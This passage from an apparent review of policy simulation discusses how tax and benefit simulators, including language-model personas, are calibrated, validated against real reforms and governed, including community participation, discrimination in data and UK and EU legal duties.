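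Modellers can also rescale the agents' responses, for example by dividing them by four if simulated workers react to a past tax change four times as strongly as real workers did. But a single factor can hide differences between groups. Suppose that everyone earns about the same, and that the elasticity of taxable income is 0.7 for second earners, who are 10% of workers, and 0.2 for everyone else. The average is 0.25, so a model that gives everyone 0.25 will match the total response. If a reform cuts the share of extra income that people keep by 10%, the model will predict that second earners' income falls by 2.5%, when it will actually fall by about 7%.

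*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* calibrated agents to real behaviour during the pandemic in the United Arab Emirates. Ten personas estimated how likely they were to go to work, shop or stay at home under each day's restrictions. The researchers then fitted a straight line for each of six behaviours to convert the personas' average probability into the change recorded in Google's mobility data. This step reduced the typical error on later dates from 78.3 to 25.8.

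The calibrated agents beat a standard statistical model by 21% on average but were better on only three of the six behaviours. Most of the advantage came from workplaces, where the statistical model did unusually badly. Without workplaces, the agents' average error was higher than the statistical model's (29.4 versus 24.9). The calibration used only the average across all ten personas, so it could not show whether construction workers and office staff responded differently.

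Mi and colleagues' *Economic World Model* trains a model by penalising errors in the spread of spending and working hours within each group of households, as well as errors for individual households. Mi and colleagues checked the model's predictions for 2020 to 2024 by income, by age, and by whether a household's income had fallen, stayed stable or risen. The typical predicted change in spending was about right for households with stable or rising incomes. For households whose incomes fell, the model predicted a median drop in spending of about 8%, but the real drop was about 3%. A planner using this model could overestimate how much a benefit for people who lose income would support spending.

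This is part of the test that a tax simulator needs, because it uses later data and examines groups. But it covers how households behaved in later years, not how they responded to a particular reform. People may react differently to losing income through redundancy than through a tax rise.

### Testing a simulator on a real reform

A fuller test, proposed in the previous section, is to predict a real reform's effect on each group without having seen the results. Economists have run such tests on conventional models. In the late 1990s, Mexico's PROGRESA programme began paying poor rural families whose children attended school, starting in randomly chosen villages. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a model of parents' decisions without using any data from after the payments began. In 2006, they reported that its predictions tracked the measured effects on school attendance. They then used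 the model to look for a better payment schedule. It predicted that moving money from the early grades, which nearly all children attended anyway, to later ones would keep children in school longer at a similar cost, and the accuracy of its earlier predictions gives some reason to trust this one.

Most reforms aren't randomised, so the modeller has to estimate what would have happened without them. If lone parents' employment rate fell by 5 percentage points after a benefit cut, but by only 1 point among similar people unaffected by the cut, the estimated effect is a 4-point fall. This assumes that, without the cut, employment would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

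Both the prediction and the estimate are uncertain. If their typical errors are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the typical error of the difference between them is $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$. Suppose the simulator predicted a fall of 1 point, with $s_1 = 0.5$ and $s_2 = 1.2$. The prediction missed by 3 points and the typical error of the difference is 1.3, so the simulator is probably inaccurate for lone parents. For a much smaller group with $s_2 = 3$, the same miss could easily be due to chance. The modeller should describe the simulator as untested for that group, because the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish a good prediction from a bad one.

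Whether a simulator passes also depends on the objective. The table shows invented results for a reform that affects three groups of equal size.

| Average change in income | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income households | +£200 | −£100 |
| Middle-income households | +£50 | +£120 |
| High-income households | −£150 | +£80 |
| Sum with equal weights | +£100 | +£100 |
| Sum with weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 | +£375 | −£40 |

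Although the simulator was wrong about every group, a planner that maximises total income would still have judged this reform correctly. One that gives more weight to the poor would have recommended the reform even though it was harmful under that objective. Modellers therefore need to repeat the test under each objective they intend to use.

### Offering several policies instead of one

Even an accurate simulator can't determine which objective is right. Modellers can report each policy's effect on each group, with its uncertainty, and then the policy's score under several welfare functions. A reader who rejects all the welfare functions can still use the results for each group.

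Multi-objective search applies the same idea to the planner. It returns every policy for which no alternative is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Economists call these policies the Pareto set. In the earlier four-person example, policy A has a total income of 200 coins and a lowest income of 10, B has 180 and 20, and C has 100 and 25. All three belong to the set. A policy with a total of 160 and a lowest income of 15 does not, because B is better on both, so the search can exclude it without anyone deciding how much equality is worth.

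One way to find the set is to run an ordinary planner many times with different weights on the objectives, but this can miss reasonable compromises. Suppose policy D replaces B, with a total income of 150 and a lowest income of 16. Neither A nor C dominates D. But D beats A only if a coin for the poorest person counts more than 8.3 times as much as a coin of total income, and beats C only if it counts less than 5.6 times as much. No weight meets both conditions, so the planner would never choose D. Setting a floor on the lowest income solves this. If the planner maximises total income while keeping the lowest income at 15 coins or more, it chooses D.

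The set of policies can show officials how much depends on a judgement they might otherwise never have discussed. In the AI Economist team's pandemic simulator, quadrupling the weight on health relative to the economy raised federal payments from about $35 billion to $4.4 trillion. Officials given only one of these policies would not have seen how much the payments depended on that weight.

The drawback is that someone has to compare the policies that remain. With two objectives, there are usually few. If 100 policies had unrelated scores, about 5 of them would be undominated. With ten objectives, such as the incomes of ten different groups, about 94 would be undominated, so the search would rule out almost none. A minister with a week to decide can't compare 94 tax schedules. An official who already favours one policy can probably also find an objective that supports it.

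Analysts can reduce the burden by reporting where the best policy changes. In the four-person example, it changes only when $\eta$, the number that sets how quickly extra money loses its value, crosses about 0.32 or about 6.7. These thresholds are easier to discuss than a long list of scores, and people who disagree about whether $\eta$ is 1 or 2 can see that they agree on the policy.

When there are many groups, analysts usually have to cut the set of policies down to a shortlist, and leaving a policy off is also a value judgement. They could let a panel of affected people choose the shortlist, or publish the full set with it so that critics can look for a better policy among those left out.

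## Who takes part in building a simulation and who answers for it

Modellers and the officials who commission them usually choose the objective, the agents' preferences, the data and the shortlist of policies. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that the people being simulated should share in these choices and that somebody should be accountable for them. The paper is about language-model simulations of whole societies, but most of its reasoning applies to any simulator.

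One proposal sets three preconditions for using a simulation in an important decision. Governments should not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results, simulate people without their participation, or use a simulation that nobody is accountable for. Good intentions and technical skill are not enough, because a well-meaning modeller can mislead a minister with an untested model, and an accurate model can help someone who wants to harm the people in it.

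### When the data record discrimination

Suppose that 1,000 people in each of two groups are entitled to a benefit and apply for it, but officials wrongly refuse 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. The records show 600 recipients in the first group and 900 in the second. A simulator calibrated to these records predicts that raising the benefit by £500 would give the first group an extra £300,000 and the second an extra £450,000. Later records will match the prediction as long as officials keep refusing the same share of each group. Readers will see low take-up in the first group and may attribute it to its members' behaviour. A planner relying on the model could not recommend retraining the officials, because the model doesn't include them.

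Luo and colleagues argue that collecting more data cannot solve this problem, because the historical records used to test a model are a product of discriminatory policy. The harm can also grow over time, because once a simulated result enters the official record, later modellers may treat it as fact and calibrate their models to it.

They are right about the records in the example but too pessimistic about other evidence. Researchers can measure discrimination by sending matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that American employers called back applicants with white-sounding names about 50% more often than similar applicants with Black-sounding names. A similar test of benefit officials would let a modeller separate the officials' refusals from the applicants' behaviour. Each test covers only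 one kind of decision, however, and the people affected may know best which decision to test.

Under the first precondition, a simulation that predicts how marginalised groups behave should not play a significant role in policy unless its modellers check it against the community's own reports, produce the calibration data with the community, and state which differences and behaviours the model leaves out. If they cannot do this, Luo and colleagues want them to limit the simulation to groups for which they can validate it and to say so prominently in the policy record.

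When a simulation leaves out a group, the planner scores that group as if it gained and lost nothing, even if the record notes the omission. For example, the distributional analysis in the Scottish Government's *Scottish Budget 2026 to 2027* does not model Scotland's changes to disability benefits, so the charts comparing Scottish policy with policy elsewhere in the UK show no effect from those changes. The method annex explains this, but a minister who looks only at the charts would not know.

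Excluding only the doubtful predictions about behaviour would often be better. A microsimulation can still calculate what disabled people are entitled to, and a modeller can check whether the best policy changes between low and high take-up, as with the different assumptions about how couples share income. The best argument for excluding more than that is that officials tend to reduce a range to its midpoint, which makes a guess about a marginalised group look like a finding.

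### Misuse of accurate models

Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulation of immigrants' behaviour. A government could use it to find out which kinds of support improve immigrants' employment, education, housing or access to healthcare. Another government could use the same simulation to plan deportations or justify harsher treatment of one nationality.

Benefit rules are a less dramatic example. Suppose a model correctly predicts that each extra document required on a form makes 10% of the remaining claimants give up. A ministry that wants to reach more people can use the model to work out that dropping three documents would raise claims by 37%, and one that wants to save money without announcing a cut can work out that adding three would reduce claims by 27%. A more accurate model helps both ministries, even though their aims are opposite. Better models of small groups, which the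 previous section treated as progress, therefore also make those groups easier to target.

Zheng and colleagues warned that someone could manipulate a future version of the AI Economist to increase inequality and hide this behind an AI system's results. They released their environment and sample training code anyway, arguing that openness would help people debate the work. Salesforce hired outside reviewers from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility for the later pandemic simulator. They also warned of discrimination if officials used a simulation whose data were not broken down by race, sex or age. Besides the access restrictions described earlier, Salesforce made users of the code agree to a code of conduct.

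Restricting access makes casual misuse harder but also hinders critics who want to check the model. It does little to stop a government that has its own modellers and data. Luo and colleagues trace the danger to the unequal power between institutions and the people they simulate. But a government planning mass deportations is unlikely to give immigrants a say in its model. Participation therefore protects people best when the government already wants to help them. Otherwise, they need legal limits on what the government can do to them. Some groups may reasonably prefer not to be modelled in detail, even if this makes their needs harder to see.

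### What participation has changed

Luo and colleagues want affected communities to help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model, rather than only comment on finished results. They also want these communities to receive the results in plain language, compare them with their own experience and have a formal chance to contest them.

SIPHER, a British research consortium, came closer to this than most modelling projects. It works with the Scottish Government, Greater Manchester and Sheffield to develop models for reducing health inequalities. From autumn 2020, it also worked with panels of local people in Sheffield, Greater Manchester and Fife, which originally had 27 members in total. Some had experienced homelessness, unemployment, addiction or serious mental illness. They met researchers for half a day three or four times a year and were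 offered payment.

The panels helped write their own evaluation, *Evaluating participant experiences of Community Panels to scrutinise policy modelling* (Stewart, Such and the panels, 2024). Members found early meetings full of jargon, and everyone struggled with an online map of the economy that had hundreds of nodes. A later session on housing and health went much better. It started from blank paper and members' own experience, and members brought up the particular difficulties that Black people face.

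The panels commented on measures for the models, identified factors missing from diagrams of cause and effect, and criticised tools designed for policymakers. SIPHER (2023) describes showing a draft list of measures of an inclusive economy to the panels, its government partners and outside experts, and then refining it. Tsuchiya, Wickramasekera and Field (2022) report that panel members also made suggestions for a review that clarified the wording of the consortium's seven wellbeing indicators. Commenting on measures gives the panels influence over values, because an objective can include only outcomes that the model measures. But several groups commented on both sets of measures, so it is hard to tell which changes came from the panels.

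The panels had no say over the topics, which SIPHER and its government partners had chosen before the panels existed. One member had hoped for "more input into what is being studied". By Luo and colleagues' standard, the panels took part in designing the measures but not in setting the agenda.

Residents had more influence over a flood model in Pickering, a town in Yorkshire. After floods in 2007, local people and academics worked on the problem together. An earlier plan for flood walls had not qualified for national funding, and the group wanted to know whether holding water back upstream would help. The academics built a new model to test this, and its results suggested that small barriers upstream could reduce flooding. The idea became part of a government-funded scheme. Participation here changed which policy the modellers tested. But most people in a town want less flooding, whereas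 a tax change usually benefits some people at others' expense.

### Who the participants represent and what they cost

Seven of SIPHER's 27 original panel members had left by 2023, mostly because they had serious health problems or had started paid work that clashed with the meetings. The panels therefore lost particular kinds of people, as surveys do. They were also small enough to miss some groups by chance. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a randomly chosen panel of 27 has a 25% chance of including nobody from it, and a panel of nine has a 63% chance.

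Whether a small panel is enough depends on what it is for. A modeller who wants to know how many families a late benefit payment would harm needs a survey. But one person who has been harmed by a late payment may be enough to show the modeller that late payments cause harm at all. A random panel of 27 would have a 75% chance of including at least one member of a group that makes up 5% of the population.

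But when a panel decides how much each outcome should count, its preferences stand in for everyone else's. A panel chosen by lottery, or a vote like those discussed earlier, would have a better claim to make that decision than volunteers recruited by local organisations.

Luo and colleagues also go too far in treating any difference between a model's results and a community's reports as a failure of the model. People know their own circumstances but may not know what is typical. If panel members say that nobody they know claims a benefit but the model predicts that 60% of eligible people do, the modeller should investigate before deciding which is wrong.

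Participation takes time and money. If all 27 people attend four half-day meetings a year, they spend a total of 54 days in meetings, and SIPHER also had to pay the community organisations and prepare accessible sessions. Ministers may want a policy much sooner. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes seeing four men from the same school create policies overnight in a room in Downing Street.

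That account is also relevant to Luo and colleagues' concern that simulations could replace democratic debate. They argue that political questions can start to look technical, which shifts authority to the modellers and their clients because legislators and the public can't challenge the assumptions. This is a serious risk, but some policies were never properly debated. If a simulation had shown the four men which people would lose money, they might have made a better decision.

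Governments can reduce the cost of public participation by involving people in building a model instead of in every use of it. Officials may reuse a microsimulation for years, so a panel that notices the model omits a group could improve many later analyses.

Participants can also be consulted and then ignored. Gilbert describes how the Ministry of Justice launched a £3.7 billion reform of probation in 2014 without a pilot and despite objections from probation staff. Ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. Modellers could make it harder to treat a panel as a formality by publishing what its members asked for, what changed as a result, and the reasons for each refusal.

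### What governments use now

Governments routinely use conventional microsimulation and publish its results. In its analysis of the October 2026 Budget, HM Treasury estimates that all but the richest fifth of households will gain on average in 2027–28. It says the figures exclude business taxes, the minimum wage and the effects of government borrowing. All five charts in the analysis divide households only by income.

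According to HM Treasury's *Supporting documents for Budget 2025*, the department also publishes the assumptions behind the estimated cost of each Budget measure, including adjustments for behaviour and the main uncertainties. However, its charts of gains and losses come from an internal model, so outsiders can read about the method but can't rerun the analysis.

The Scottish Government uses UKMOD, the open-access model behind the basic income study, and publishes the tax and benefit settings for each comparison. Its annex also lists assumptions that affect particular groups, such as that household members share all their income and that health spending depends mainly on age and sex. The analysis therefore counts a disabled person who can't get a doctor's appointment as receiving about as much healthcare as other people of the same age and sex.

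Outside researchers can also use UKMOD. ISER, the University of Essex institute that developed the model, compares incomes with and without the autumn 2025 Budget for each year from 2026 to 2030 in its *Policy impact assessment*. A second team can catch mistakes in the rules or the code. But UKMOD and PolicyEngine's British model both start from the Family Resources Survey, so their results could agree even if both include too few of the people the survey misses.

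Official accounts of AI in policy simulation describe much more limited use. In its record of the PolicyEngine pilot described earlier, HM Treasury names the Chief Data Officer as the responsible official but enters "N/A" for appeals and review.

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, describes its tool Echo in *Before It Goes Public*. An official pastes in a draft announcement, and AI personas based on transcripts of real focus groups react to it. The team tried it on a $2 billion scheme to help employers raise low wages. A small-business owner persona objected to the cost, while a "critical intellectual" questioned the policy itself rather than the wording of the announcement, asking what would change once the three years of funding ended.

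GovTech treats the personas' reactions as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and still runs focus groups. This is a sensible use of personas, although people left out of the earlier focus groups may also be missing from the tool.

Policy Atlas and Kanders (2026), in *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*, report a pilot of their tool with 40 users at Britain's Department of Health and Social Care. The tool finds and summarises research but does not simulate people. None of these official accounts describes a government letting a reinforcement-learning planner or a simulated electorate choose a tax or benefit.

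Companies that sell simulated populations make broader claims. Luo and colleagues say that many of these products are designed for short-term marketing questions, don't disclose how their agents work, and offer little support for calibration or measuring uncertainty. A government contract would show that officials bought such a product, but not that it predicted anything correctly or influenced a decision. McKelvey's *SimPolitics* traces big promises in this field back more than six decades and describes simulations built to win election campaigns and predict coups.

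### Legal duties

In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies, including the Treasury, to have "due regard" to eliminating discrimination and advancing equality of opportunity for groups defined by characteristics such as age, disability, race and sex. Officials often use an equality impact assessment to record how they considered these aims. The duty governs how public bodies reach a decision, so a minister who has properly considered a policy's harm to disabled people may still choose it.

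In 2020, the Court of Appeal applied this duty to software, ruling that South Wales Police had breached it by not doing enough to check whether its facial recognition system was biased by race or sex. The supplier's wish to keep details confidential did not excuse the force. By the same reasoning, a ministry that relied on a simulator to set a disability benefit might have to check how well it represents disabled people, even if a private company owned the model. This is an inference, and a court might treat a simulator differently because it only advises officials.

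The Treasury has said it would carry out an equality impact assessment if it adopted PolicyEngine, to check that the results do not unfairly disadvantage any demographic group. The assessment would need results by protected characteristics such as disability, race and sex. Income is not one of them, so results by income alone would not be enough. Scotland and Wales have a separate duty that covers disadvantage linked to income, but it applies only to strategic decisions.

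For the United States, Luo and colleagues cite the constitutional right to equal protection and disparate-impact law, which covers policies that disproportionately harm a protected group. They argue that to use these protections, people must trace the harm to a decision by an identifiable person or body, which is impossible if the modeller's choices are secret. Disclosure would only partly solve this, because equal protection claims generally require proof of intentional discrimination, and an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority.

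The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems that help authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits as high-risk. That category does not appear to cover a simulator that only estimates how a reform would affect a population, even though the reform could change the eligibility of millions of people.

### Reports and independent validation

Luo and colleagues propose that developers publish "simulation development and deployment reports" to make these choices traceable. Developers would state who built the simulation and how, whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that was sufficient. They would also explain who should interpret the results and how, and would keep updating the report to show where officials had used the simulation and what went well or badly.

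Salesforce's "simulation card" for the pandemic simulator already listed the simulator's data sources, assumptions, limitations and basic performance. The proposed reports would add the history of the simulation's use. Luo and colleagues also want the official record to show which person or body made each important choice. For example, if a ministry published only one of the UKMOD study's two conflicting results on child poverty, the record would show who made that choice, and critics could ask them to explain it.

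Luo and colleagues also say that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation. A ministry that wants to cut a benefit has an interest in a model that predicts little hardship, and a validator who depends on the ministry for future work may hesitate to object. Independent validators would need their own funding, access to the data and permission to publish unwelcome results. Most microsimulation models are proprietary or expensive to use, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Enhancing, localising and democratising tax-benefit policy analysis*, so outsiders often can't check them.

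Luo and colleagues think voluntary guidelines could work because the field is still small and governments are likely to adopt language-model simulations slowly. But developers with something to hide are the least likely to follow voluntary rules. Governments could require the report and an independent test before buying a simulation or using it in a decision. This requirement would also apply to companies that keep their agents secret.
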